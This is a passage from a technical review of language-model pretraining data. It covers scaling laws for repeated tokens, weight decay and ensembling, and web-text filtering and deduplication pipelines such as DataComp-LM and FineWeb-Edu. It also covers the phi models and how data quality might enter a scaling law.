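Its advice is nearly the reverse of the 2023 advice. Past a certain compute budget, a developer with a fixed corpus should train a larger model for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained the models that each law recommends. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 2023 law gives 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model's loss was 0.09 nats lower. In two tests with less compute, the new law's models had losses 0.04 and 0.01 nats lower. The 2023 law's model for the full budget also had a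 loss 0.04 nats higher than its model for half that compute.

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants underlying the 2023 law. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these constants from a fit to DeepMind's training runs. The constants explain only 71 percent of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explain 99 percent. The law's term for excess parameters had been compensating for that error. After refitting, the term has no effect and the 2023 law also favors larger models.

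This doesn't overturn the result in which a 27-percent-smaller model beat the Chinchilla choice. That test used several hundred times as much compute as the newer ones and doesn't depend on any fitted constants, though it is a single comparison. Chai and Xiong take a position in between. In their fits, a developer with a fixed corpus should increase model size and epochs together, at about the same rate, until loss stops improving. With 500 million unique tokens, that happens at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Up to that point, the exact split between model size and epochs hardly matters, and planning as if repeated tokens were new raises the loss only slightly.

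None of these laws reliably predicts the harm from repetition at the largest scales. For a 70-billion-parameter model that makes four passes over 3.8 trillion unique tokens, the full penalty formula predicts a harm of 0.014 nats. A simpler version that Lovelace and colleagues also fitted, in which the penalty is just P × R × N/U, predicts 0.001 nats. The first figure is close to the whole gain from doubling Chinchilla's data under the refitted constants (0.017 nats), while the second is negligible. For the 250-million-parameter model in the table above, the simpler version instead predicts more harm at four epochs, 0.09 nats compared with 0.03. The runs used to fit both versions only go up to about a billion parameters.

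### Spending compute to save data

The harm from repetition also depends on the training method. Weight decay shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each step, which makes it harder for the model to retain details that help with only a few passages. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, a value carried over from models trained on most of their text only once.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With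 the tuned settings, loss fell steadily as models grew, even at 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule gives for that amount of text.

They saved more data by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three models of 300 million parameters together beat the loss that a single model would reach at unlimited size, according to the fitted curve. To express such gains as data, Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the usual method would need for the same loss:

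| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best trained | Extrapolated to unlimited size |
|---|---|---|
| One model, tuned weight decay | 2.09 times the data | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble | 3.75 times (five models of 1.4 billion parameters) | 5.17 times |

The middle column is more reliable, because the last column depends on curves fitted to the results of other fitted curves. Both require a lot of compute. The ensemble of five used several thousand times as much as a Chinchilla-sized model, which for 200 million tokens would have only 10 million parameters and would read the text once. Running the ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but a developer can avoid this by training one small model on the original text plus text generated by the ensemble. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83 percent of the improvement from an ensemble eight times its size.

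Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, offer an explanation for why ensembles suit repeated data. In a simplified model that they solve mathematically, part of the error comes from the shared dataset and is common to all members of the ensemble. The rest differs between members, and averaging E members divides it by E. The part that differs is the part that keeps growing during long training on the same examples, so an ensemble can train for more epochs before its loss starts to rise. In their language-model experiments, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, for the same training compute.

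Lovelace and colleagues confirmed the effect of weight decay in their own runs, where raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. It also made models worse when they saw each token only once, so the stronger setting helps only when there is enough compute to repeat the text many times. With 250 million unique tokens, it began to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and with three times that compute it lowered the loss by 0.13 nats.

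The choice of weight decay also changed which of two kinds of language model performed better. Diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random places in a passage, whereas ordinary (autoregressive) models always predict the next token. Comparisons such as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* found that diffusion models make better use of many passes over limited text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of this advantage to the random hiding of tokens, which ordinary models can imitate.

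Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with 100 million unique tokens in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. At the usual weight decay, a 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are about level. They then trained ordinary models on both clean and masked copies of the text. This helped as much as having about 1.3 times the unique data, a much smaller gain than the earlier comparisons had suggested.

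A developer who repeats text with settings designed for a single pass will therefore overestimate the harm from repetition. It is less clear how far the savings carry over to large corpora. Kim and colleagues found similar gains at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply that the savings persist beyond that, but the *DataComp-LM* corpus is more than 2,000 times larger.

### Do larger corpora tolerate more passes?

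The 2023 formula uses the same R* for a corpus of any size. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, showed mathematically that this need not hold. They asked how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match K passes over the original. This factor is about K when K is small, so each pass helps about as much as new data. As K grows, the factor levels off at a value that depends on the size of the dataset and, in their main case, grows with the logarithm of the number of examples.

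The proof is about linear regression, not language models. It assumes that the examples contain noise, that every direction in the data varies by at least some minimum amount, that the learning rate is the best constant one, and that the number of passes is small relative to the dataset. In a second case, with no noise and with features that range from common to very rare, as words do, the plateau grows as a power of the dataset's size. The constant learning rate is the most important assumption. Yan and colleagues note that if the learning rate shrinks during training, as it usually does, one pass already gets close to the best possible result in the first case, and the benefit of repetition no longer grows without limit as the dataset grows.

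They also trained a language model with 300 million parameters on 0.2 to 2 billion unique tokens. They recorded the number of epochs at which the repeated corpus was worth only three quarters as much as the same number of new tokens. That number rose slowly with the size of the corpus. By their fit, making the corpus ten times larger adds fewer than two epochs.

Enlarging the corpus at a fixed model size also increases the amount of unique text per parameter. Chai and Xiong varied corpus size and unique text per parameter separately and found that the latter matters more. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the number of epochs with the lowest loss fell from about 15 for 127 million parameters to about 4 for 2 billion. When they gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed near 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion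 parameters. A developer who enlarges the corpus and the model together should therefore not expect the best number of epochs to rise.

Overtraining does seem to raise the tolerance. Chai and Xiong measured when the average repeated token is worth half a new one, and fitted

critical epochs = 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This gives about 5.5 epochs at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at Llama 3 70B's ratio of 214. The second figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model used in the fit had 361 million parameters. Weight decay, which the runs did not use, would probably have raised the limit.

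*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite trend. In its fits to models of 14 to 600 million parameters, repeated tokens become less valuable as the supply of fresh data grows. Chai and Xiong attribute the conflict to how a token's value is estimated. Loss changes so little with added data that a tiny error in a fitted curve causes a large error in the estimate, so they read the values from measured single-epoch runs instead. Their method is more direct, but the two teams disagree about the direction of the effect, and both worked with small models.

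### Does better text tolerate more passes?

If good text could be usefully repeated more times than ordinary web text, a strict filter would do even less harm than these formulas suggest. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* raises this possibility and notes that the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 saw gains from repeating synthetic data for up to 12 epochs.

In the most direct test, Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, a part of the FineWeb corpus filtered for educational value, and found almost no difference from ordinary FineWeb. The coefficient of the overfitting penalty was 0.022, against 0.023 for ordinary FineWeb, and overfitting began after a similar number of epochs. The filtering therefore did not make the tokens more repeatable, though it may make each one more useful.

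The effect of repetition differed clearly between kinds of text when Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources. Every source helped for at least four epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on code had risen well above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen at all. Repetition did more harm with sources that had a less varied distribution of tokens, and code is the least varied of the seven. A developer who repeats every source equally often will probably overuse the code before the books.

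### Why a heavily repeated subset is different

Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform like one half its size. Each unique token appeared only 1.1 times on average, far less often than in a harmless four-epoch run. This average is misleading because the repeats were all of a small amount of text.

Chai and Xiong measure repetition by multiplying the number of repeats by the number of parameters and dividing by the number of unique tokens. When the whole corpus is repeated, the extra loss compared with fresh data is roughly proportional to this quantity. Four epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter give about 0.6, which corresponds to a small extra loss of about 0.03 nats per token. The quantity is much larger, about 800, for the repeated subset in the 2022 experiment. The model had eight parameters for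 each token in that subset, so it could memorize it.

Chai and Xiong also isolated the effect of concentrating repeats in a smaller subset of the data. In one run, half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw twice. In another, a third came from a smaller subset that it saw four times. Both runs had the same number of unique tokens and the same total number of repeats, but the second run had a slightly higher loss.

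The timing of the repeats also matters. Going through the corpus in the same order every epoch gave nearly the same loss as reshuffling it each time. Repeating each portion many times in a row before moving to the next gave a much higher loss, by more than a nat per token in the worst case.

No single formula yet covers both repeating a whole corpus and repeating only a subset. The whole-corpus formula, scaled by the subset's share of training, overstates the harm from repeating a subset about fourfold. The measured harm also grows more slowly with the number of repeats than the formula predicts. The whole-corpus penalty rises without limit, but the harm from a subset peaks and then declines. The regression model of Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduces this peak but does not predict its height for a given language model.

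## How much does selecting better text gain at a fixed compute budget?

Developers throw away nearly all of the web text they collect. Shankar, one of the developers of *DataComp-LM*, says in the lecture *Dataset Design for Large Language Models* that the project's pipeline keeps about 1.4 percent of the documents in its raw pool. When text is plentiful, selection is worthwhile if the chosen text produces a better model than the same amount of ordinary text. The resulting models do perform better on benchmark questions, often by a wide margin, though it is less clear what the filters are selecting.

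### From web page to training text

Common Crawl stores each page as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page, and also supplies a plain-text version. The plain text is full of menus, login prompts and copyright notices, so the DataComp-LM team went back to the HTML and extracted the text again with a program that drops most of this clutter. A small classifier then estimated how likely each document was to be in English, and the team dropped the rest. Further rules removed documents from blocklisted sites, very short or very long documents, and documents with heavy repetition or too few common words such as "the" and "of". (A list of image file names fails that last test.)

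To find copies, the team used a Bloom filter, a compact record of the word sequences that have already appeared. The program checks each document in turn, looking up every run of 13 tokens in each paragraph. If the record already contains more than 80 percent of these runs, the program deletes the paragraph, and it applies the same test to the document as a whole. Otherwise it adds the new runs to the record. Paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens are exempt. When the team lowered that limit to 5, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 32.5 percent on MMLU instead of 44.3, apparently because the program had deleted too many legitimate short passages, such as lists.

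The last step is a quality classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web documents. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by GPT-4, and from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier uses only words and pairs of words, so it trains in minutes and can score billions of documents with little compute. The team kept the highest-scoring tenth of the documents.

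| After this step | Share of original documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 100% |
| Language detection | about 45% |
| Other rules | about 20% |
| Deduplication | about 14% |
| Quality classifier | about 1.4% |

Shankar does not give the deduplication figure directly, but it follows from the last row, because the classifier keeps one document in ten.

How much text a filtering step removes depends on which steps ran before it. *Dolma* (2024), which describes another open corpus, reports that language detection removed 62 percent of its web text by size. The *Olmo 3* developers ran language detection after the other rules because it is the slowest. It removed only another 2.5 percent of the pool, presumably because most foreign-language pages had already failed the other rules.

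For languages other than English, the same steps leave very little text. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German-first model for phones, describes one crawl of 2.3 billion documents, of which only 0.83 percent were in German. Filtering rules cut this share to 0.16 percent and deduplication cut it to 0.08 percent, or 1.9 million documents, before the developers applied any quality classifier.

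### Changing only the corpus

Li and colleagues trained every model with the same recipe and number of tokens, changing only the text, so they could measure the effect of each step. They averaged the results on 22 tasks that give stable scores even for small models, and rescaled them so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. Each row comes from a separate experiment, so the rows do not add up to a total.

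| Step | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the text again from HTML | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Deduplication | 24.7 | 26.8 |
| Quality classifier | 27.5 | 30.2 |

Text extraction helped the most, even though it doesn't judge whether a document is good. More elaborate ways of choosing documents did worse than the simple classifier. Having a language model judge whether each document was useful gave a score of 28.6. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most gave 26.1, lower than with no selection.

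The gains held up in larger runs. With 7 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, the best existing public corpus the team tested scored 36.9, and text chosen by the classifier scored 41.0. Stricter filtering helped within the range they tried. Keeping the top 20 percent of documents gave 38.7, and keeping the top 15 percent gave 39.8.

Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64 percent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens and took 6.6 times as much compute. People usually quote this 6.6-fold difference as the value of careful selection, but the two models differ in more than their text, so the comparison is not controlled. Llama 3 8B is also heavily overtrained. By the Chinchilla formula, the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model falls by only 0.03 to 0.05 nats between 2.6 trillion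 and 15 trillion tokens, depending on the constants used. A small model that has already trained on 300 tokens per parameter gains so little from more tokens that modestly better text can replace a great deal of compute.

### FineWeb and its educational tenth

A cleaner test compares a corpus with a stricter selection from the same corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Basic filtering left 36 trillion tokens, deduplication cut this to 20 trillion, and further filtering left the 15 trillion that make up FineWeb.

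Some of those rules came from a systematic search. The researchers took a better and a worse version of one old crawl, computed more than 50 statistics for each, and looked for the ones that differed most between the two. For instance, documents in which few lines end with punctuation were much more common in the worse version. They tried 16 rules based on these differences and kept three, which together removed 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one point.

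Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions emphasized grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise the model favored highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A small classifier trained on these scores then rated all of FineWeb. Documents with a score of 3 or more became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of the original.

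The researchers trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57. Guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, so the model's margin over guessing grew by half. The FineWeb-Edu model had already reached 33.6 percent after 38 billion tokens. On this one test, then, selection saved up to nine tenths of the training compute. (That leaves out the cost of scoring the corpus, which took 6,000 hours of GPU time, but a developer pays it only once.)

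The same selection made the model worse at predicting some kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues measured how well the two models predicted text from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while the FineWeb model was generally better on broad web text, Reddit and Twitter. The classifier had favored topics such as education and history over business, entertainment and travel. Even the cutoff of 3 was a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on tests such as HellaSwag, where the model must judge how an everyday situation is likely to continue. In terms of effective data, a FineWeb-Edu token is therefore worth several ordinary tokens for MMLU but less than one for predicting Reddit threads.

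### What removing copies contributes

Researchers first argued for deduplication as much to reduce memorization as to improve performance. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4, a public web corpus: the original, one with no near-duplicate documents, and one with no repeated 50-token strings. Models trained on the deduplicated versions produced memorized text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

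*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on deduplicated data memorize less. The protection was weaker for passages that had many copies in the original dataset, probably because deduplication missed some of them. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which introduced an open model, argued that any model meant for public use should be trained on deduplicated data even if its loss and test scores don't improve, because reducing memorization also reduces how much training data the model leaks.

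*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found that models trained only on filtered and deduplicated web text could match OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Many developers had believed that a good model needed hand-picked sources such as books and papers. In tests on several corpora, in which models of 1 and 3 billion parameters were trained, filtering and deduplication each improved results significantly. Because careful processing of a poor source could substitute for a better source, later projects put much effort into Common Crawl.

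More deduplication is not always better. In the DataComp-LM experiments, removing only exact copies of whole documents cut 13 percent of the tokens and raised the score by 1.3 points. The Bloom filter cut 26 percent and raised the score by 2.1 points. A combination of three other methods cut 41 percent but also raised the score by 2.1 points, so the extra deletions produced no further gain.

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 crawls together, working backward from the newest. This shrank the corpus to 4 trillion tokens but barely improved the model. It removed about 90 percent of the text from one 2013 crawl. They trained one model on the text that remained from that crawl and another on the text they had removed, after deduplicating the removed text by itself. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The remaining text had more advertisements, lists of keywords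 and bad formatting.

Plausibly, good pages stay online and turn up in crawl after crawl, while much of what appears only once is junk. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each crawl separately, which lets a page survive once per crawl, the corpus matched RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out small clusters can do harm.

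### The phi models

Microsoft's *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) made a bold early claim for data quality. It introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes Python code. Microsoft trained phi-1 for four days on eight GPUs, using 6 billion tokens of code and related web text selected for their value to a learner, and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated by GPT-3.5.

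On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems scored by testing whether the code works, phi-1 solved 50.6 percent at the first attempt. StarCoder, an open model with twelve times as many parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens and solved 33.6 percent. A smaller phi model with 350 million parameters solved 45 percent.

Gunasekar and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unselected code levelled off at 12 percent on HumanEval. The same model trained on the selected code reached nearly 18 percent in fewer steps, and adding the generated textbooks raised the score to 20 percent. Selection accounts for only a small part of the headline result.

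Much of the rest came from a short final training stage, before which phi-1 scored 29 percent on HumanEval. That stage used about 180 million tokens of generated exercises in which a description of a function precedes the code. HumanEval problems have the same form, so critics could reasonably suspect that the exercises had trained the model for that particular test.

The Microsoft team anticipated this objection. They searched the exercises for passages shared with HumanEval and found no real copies. They then removed exercises that resembled HumanEval problems in meaning or structure and retrained the model. Even at the strictest setting, which removed more than 40 percent of the exercises, the model still beat StarCoder. Colleagues who had not seen the exercises also wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' answers. Phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51.

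The pruning experiment is good evidence against simple copying. The results on the new problems are less reassuring than the team suggests, because a 17-point lead on HumanEval shrank to one point on them. The two tests use different scoring, so the leads are not directly comparable, but one would expect a smaller lead on the new problems if part of the HumanEval lead came from familiarity with its format.

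The team acknowledged that phi-1's skills are narrow. It knows mainly Python, is weak on less common software packages, and does worse when a request contains grammatical mistakes. The team did not think any of these limits was fundamental, and their next model, phi-1.5, was partly an attempt to show this. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes how they kept phi-1's data and added about 20 billion tokens of generated text on 20,000 topics, including science, daily activities and how people think. Models had written all of the training text except the original 6 billion tokens of code. The phi results are therefore at least as much about generated text as about selection. Producing good data also took considerable effort. The team reports that building such a dataset required repeated revision, careful choice of topics and a good understanding of what the model did not yet know.

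### Recent small models

Newer work also finds gains from selection, though much of it uses models with a billion parameters or fewer. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) extended classifier-based selection to languages other than English. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text matched the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15 percent of the training tokens. FineWeb-Edu gave a similar saving on the same benchmark.

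*FLUX* (2026) suggests that a developer can get these gains while discarding less text. Its pipeline removes unwanted lines from a document and discards the whole document only if the removed lines make up more than 5 percent of it. After deduplication, it retained 9.7 percent more tokens than the DataComp-LM pipeline and 11.1 percent more than FineWeb's. A model with 530 million parameters still had a higher average score when trained on this text than when trained on text from either of the other pipelines. At least some of the text that earlier pipelines discarded was therefore worth keeping, and a developer can sometimes improve quality and quantity together.

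Many reports on small models can't show how much selection contributed, because their developers trained no model without it. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a model with 135 million parameters, for which the developers kept 3.0 million of 9.7 million candidate records. They are unusually frank that they can't credit any of its benchmark results to a particular filter, because they had no matched run for comparison.

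### What the classifier rewards

Stricter quality filtering can make a language model worse. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) was an early test of this. Gao trained a classifier to recognize web pages that Reddit users had linked to, following the method used to filter GPT-3's training data, and used it to make several training sets of 40 gigabytes each. The mildest filter discarded 41 percent of documents and the strictest 93 percent. As the filter became stricter, models with 1.3 billion parameters improved at first and then got worse. On almost every task, some milder filter did better than the strictest one. The filter for GPT-3 had been stricter still, discarding about 98.7 percent of documents.

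Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working well once people optimize for it. A higher score usually means a better document when scores are middling, but when they are very high it mostly means a closer resemblance to the pages that Reddit users link to. To check this, Gao counted documents that read like books. Junk doesn't read like a book, so a true quality filter should have raised the share of such documents. The share held steady until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of documents, and then fell sharply.

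This seems to contradict the DataComp-LM result, in which keeping 10 percent beat keeping 20. The results probably differ because the filters used different examples of good text. When Li and colleagues used pages linked from Reddit as their examples and kept the top 10 percent, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.7. With Wikipedia it scored 35.7. Both scores are below the 36.9 of RefinedWeb, which uses no quality classifier, so strict filtering with those examples lowered the score, as Gao had found. The score reached 41.0 only when the examples were the instructions and simple explanations.

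Shankar says nobody really knows why those examples work so well, but offers some guesses, including that questions and answers resemble the tests. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because fewer than 0.01 percent of the documents shared a run of 13 tokens with any of the 53 evaluation tasks. But a web page can share an exam's style and subject matter without sharing its sentences. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a family of small models, chooses examples by their results, so it doesn't need to explain why they work. It assumes that text that improves a model during training will also make a good example for the classifier.

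According to Nait Saada and colleagues, the gap between test scores and loss on the reference set arises because the classifier ranks documents by how common their type is in that set relative to the web. Suppose that chatty answers make up 20 percent of the reference set and 10 percent of the web, while worked science explanations make up 5 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the web. Chat is then 2 times as common in the reference set as on the web, and science explanations are 50 times as common. A strict filter therefore keeps the science and discards the chat, although the reference set contains four times as much chat as science. The resulting model is good at science explanations and bad at chat, so its score on a science exam goes up, but so does its average loss on the reference set.

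The researchers confirmed this by sorting a reference set into ten groups by classifier score. As they made the filter stricter, models became steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also the closest to the science test. In effect, the classifier filters the reference set as well as the web, and the text it scores highly in both resembles the benchmarks.

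Training on filtered text can give better results than training on the reference text used to guide the filtering. Nait Saada and colleagues took the top 20 percent of a web corpus as a reference set, which was large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained on this set reached 50.1 percent accuracy. A model trained on the 1 percent of documents that a new classifier ranked highest, using the same reference set, reached 53.8 percent. They also tried a method that imitates the reference set as closely as possible. When the reference was a general collection of instructions and answers, this method gave a lower loss on that collection than the classifier did, but worse test results.

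They conclude that a quality filter works mainly by removing bad text, and that its scores should count only as a way to bring training closer to the tests. The second conclusion may be too harsh, because people want a model to learn school science and general knowledge, and the DataComp-LM gains appeared in an average over 22 varied tasks. Still, the finding means that a saving measured on MMLU can't be taken as a general improvement in the model.

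Writing style also affects the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia and keep the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. About 6 or 7 percent of the documents went from rejected to accepted.

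Part of the problem comes from the language model whose scores the classifier had learned to imitate. People who rated 100 of the documents by the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average, although Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents on which rewriting made the most difference. They did not train models on the rewritten text, so the tidier version could really be more useful and deserve its higher score.

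### Selection with text to spare

In all the controlled comparisons, the researchers had more text than they needed. Gao kept every training set at 40 gigabytes by drawing on more of the crawl when the filter was stricter. Nait Saada and colleagues used only filters that left enough text to avoid repetition. The FineWeb-Edu model was trained on about a quarter of its corpus. These experiments therefore measure the gain from better text when compute is the limit and enough text remains after filtering.

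A run of 15 trillion tokens, by contrast, would go through FineWeb once but through FineWeb-Edu about eleven and a half times. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, that many passes are worth about 11 trillion fresh tokens, so a FineWeb-Edu token would need to be only a third more useful than a FineWeb token to compensate, a much smaller advantage than the savings on MMLU imply. But the formula leaves out the harm from overfitting, which could be large at that many passes, and the savings were measured in runs that repeated no tokens. Only training runs long enough to repeat FineWeb-Edu can show whether it keeps its lead.

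The 3.8 trillion tokens in the filtered corpus of *DataComp-LM* also include duplicate text. The team divided the pool into 100 parts to spread the work over many machines and deduplicated each part separately, so a page with copies in several parts remained in each of them. The team had hoped such pages would be rare, but Shankar reports that they were not.

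## Can data quality be written into a scaling law?

FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb in runs of 350 billion tokens, but to predict the size of its lead at 15 trillion, a developer needs a scaling law that includes quality. In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, better text could act like a larger number of tokens D, raise the exponent β or lower the floor E. These effects can look the same in a small experiment but lead to very different forecasts for a large one.

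### Multiplier, exponent or floor

Suppose that the size of the model is fixed and that an ordinary corpus leaves a data term of 0.40 nats after 10 billion tokens. Let β be 1/3, so that a thousand times as many tokens make the data term ten times smaller. A better corpus gives a loss 0.083 nats lower at 10 billion tokens. What happens to this lead at 10 trillion tokens depends on its cause:

| What the better corpus changes | Lead at 10 billion tokens | Lead at 10 trillion tokens | Ordinary tokens needed to match one better token at 10 trillion |
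|---|---|---|---|
| Each token counts as two | 0.083 | 0.008 | 2 |
| Exponent of 0.37 | 0.083 | 0.015 | 4.3 |
| Exponent of 0.30 | 0.083 | 0 | 1 |
| Floor lower by 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | No number is enough |

With a multiplier, the better corpus's advantage in loss shrinks along with the data term, but each of its tokens remains worth two ordinary ones. With a higher exponent, each token becomes worth more ordinary tokens as the corpus grows. With a lower exponent, the advantage disappears by 10 trillion tokens, and beyond that the better corpus gives a higher loss than the ordinary one. With a lower floor, the advantage persists at any scale, and once the better corpus exceeds about 1.1 trillion tokens, no amount of ordinary text can match its loss.

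Training text can raise the fitted floor above the loss of an ideal predictor on the test text, because a model learns the probabilities of its training text, and these may be wrong for the test text. Suppose that one of two tokens always follows a certain phrase. In the test text they are equally likely, but in the training text one of them appears only a quarter of the time. A model that has learned the training text perfectly will have an average extra loss of 0.14 nats on each prediction after that phrase, and more text of the same kind won't help. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, therefore expect the fitted floor to equal the unpredictability of the test text plus a penalty for the mismatch between the training and test text.

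### A quality parameter

*Scaling Laws Revisited* treats quality as a multiplier. Its formula has a parameter Q, which is 1 for clean text and approaches 0 as the text gets worse:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

The exponent γ determines how strongly quality affects the loss. To vary Q, the researchers chose C4 documents at random and replaced half of the tokens in each with random tokens from the vocabulary. If they damaged a quarter of the documents, they set Q to 0.75. They trained a small model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of Q from 1 to 0.5, three times each. They ran a similar experiment on English-to-German translation, with blanks in place of random tokens.

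The fitted γ was 0.40 for language modelling and 0.17 for translation. Since D^β × Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, effective data falls more slowly than quality only when γ/β is below 1. The paper instead interprets γ below 1 as this kind of robustness. For language modelling, β is also 0.40, so the effective data is almost exactly D × Q, and 10 billion tokens with half of the documents damaged count as 5 billion. The damaged documents add nothing, but they do no harm beyond wasting compute. Only translation shows robustness, with a half-damaged corpus keeping about 62 percent of its value.

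The published losses agree with this multiplier up to 1 billion tokens, but not at 10 billion. The table shows how much the loss rose when half of the documents were damaged, in nats per token:

| Training tokens | Measured increase | Increase by the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The 10 billion half-damaged tokens are worth about 3.4 billion clean ones, not 5 billion, judging by a curve drawn through the clean runs. Some of the harm may therefore be permanent, as it would be if the noise had raised the loss floor. The evidence is weak because it comes from one data size, but the exchange rate between half-damaged and clean tokens may drift even in an experiment designed around a multiplier.

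The researchers used only one model size for each task, so they couldn't test how quality interacts with size. The fitted γ also depends on the training settings. It stayed near 0.39 at sensible learning rates but fell to 0.18 when the rate was too high and to 0.04 when it was too low.

A bigger limitation is that random tokens are a poor imitation of bad web text. An advertisement is grammatical, easy to predict, and may be informative, and forty copies of a good article contain no noise. For real corpora, the paper suggests measuring several defects, combining them into a weighted sum Δ, and setting Q = e^(−Δ). The developer has to choose the weights, and the paper doesn't test this method on naturally bad text.

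### Computing the multiplier from the text

An earlier attempt used properties of real text. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, defined effective tokens as

D_q = D × exp(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity)

Diversity is the text's compressed size divided by its original size, which is lower for repetitive text. Syntheticity is the geometric average of the probabilities that Llama 2 7B, an existing chat model, gives to each token. It is high for text that reads as if a model had written it. The researchers trained more than 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters on random, selected and paraphrased web text, and got c₁ = −12.8 and c₂ = 0.64.

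The negative c₁ means that less diverse text counts for more. By this formula, text that compresses to 35 percent of its size is worth 1.9 times as much per token as text that compresses to 40 percent, if syntheticity is the same. Taken literally, the formula implies that one sentence repeated forever would be close to the ideal corpus. A likelier explanation for the negative c₁ is that the paraphrased text, which was the least diverse of the three, also suited the tests, so low diversity coincided with better scores.

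The constants are hard to use elsewhere for other reasons too. Chang and colleagues fitted them to accuracy on eight tests of common-sense reasoning, not to loss, and trained their models for between about 9 and 48 passes over the data. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the true accuracies, but this was measured on the same kind of runs used to fit the constants. With unlimited parameters and data, the fitted formula gives an accuracy of 114 percent, which the researchers cap at 100.

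### Twenty-three versions of the web

If the only effect of quality were to multiply D, corpora made from the same source would share α, β and E and differ only in B. Ardalani and colleagues fitted the five constants separately for each of 23 corpora and found that all five varied.

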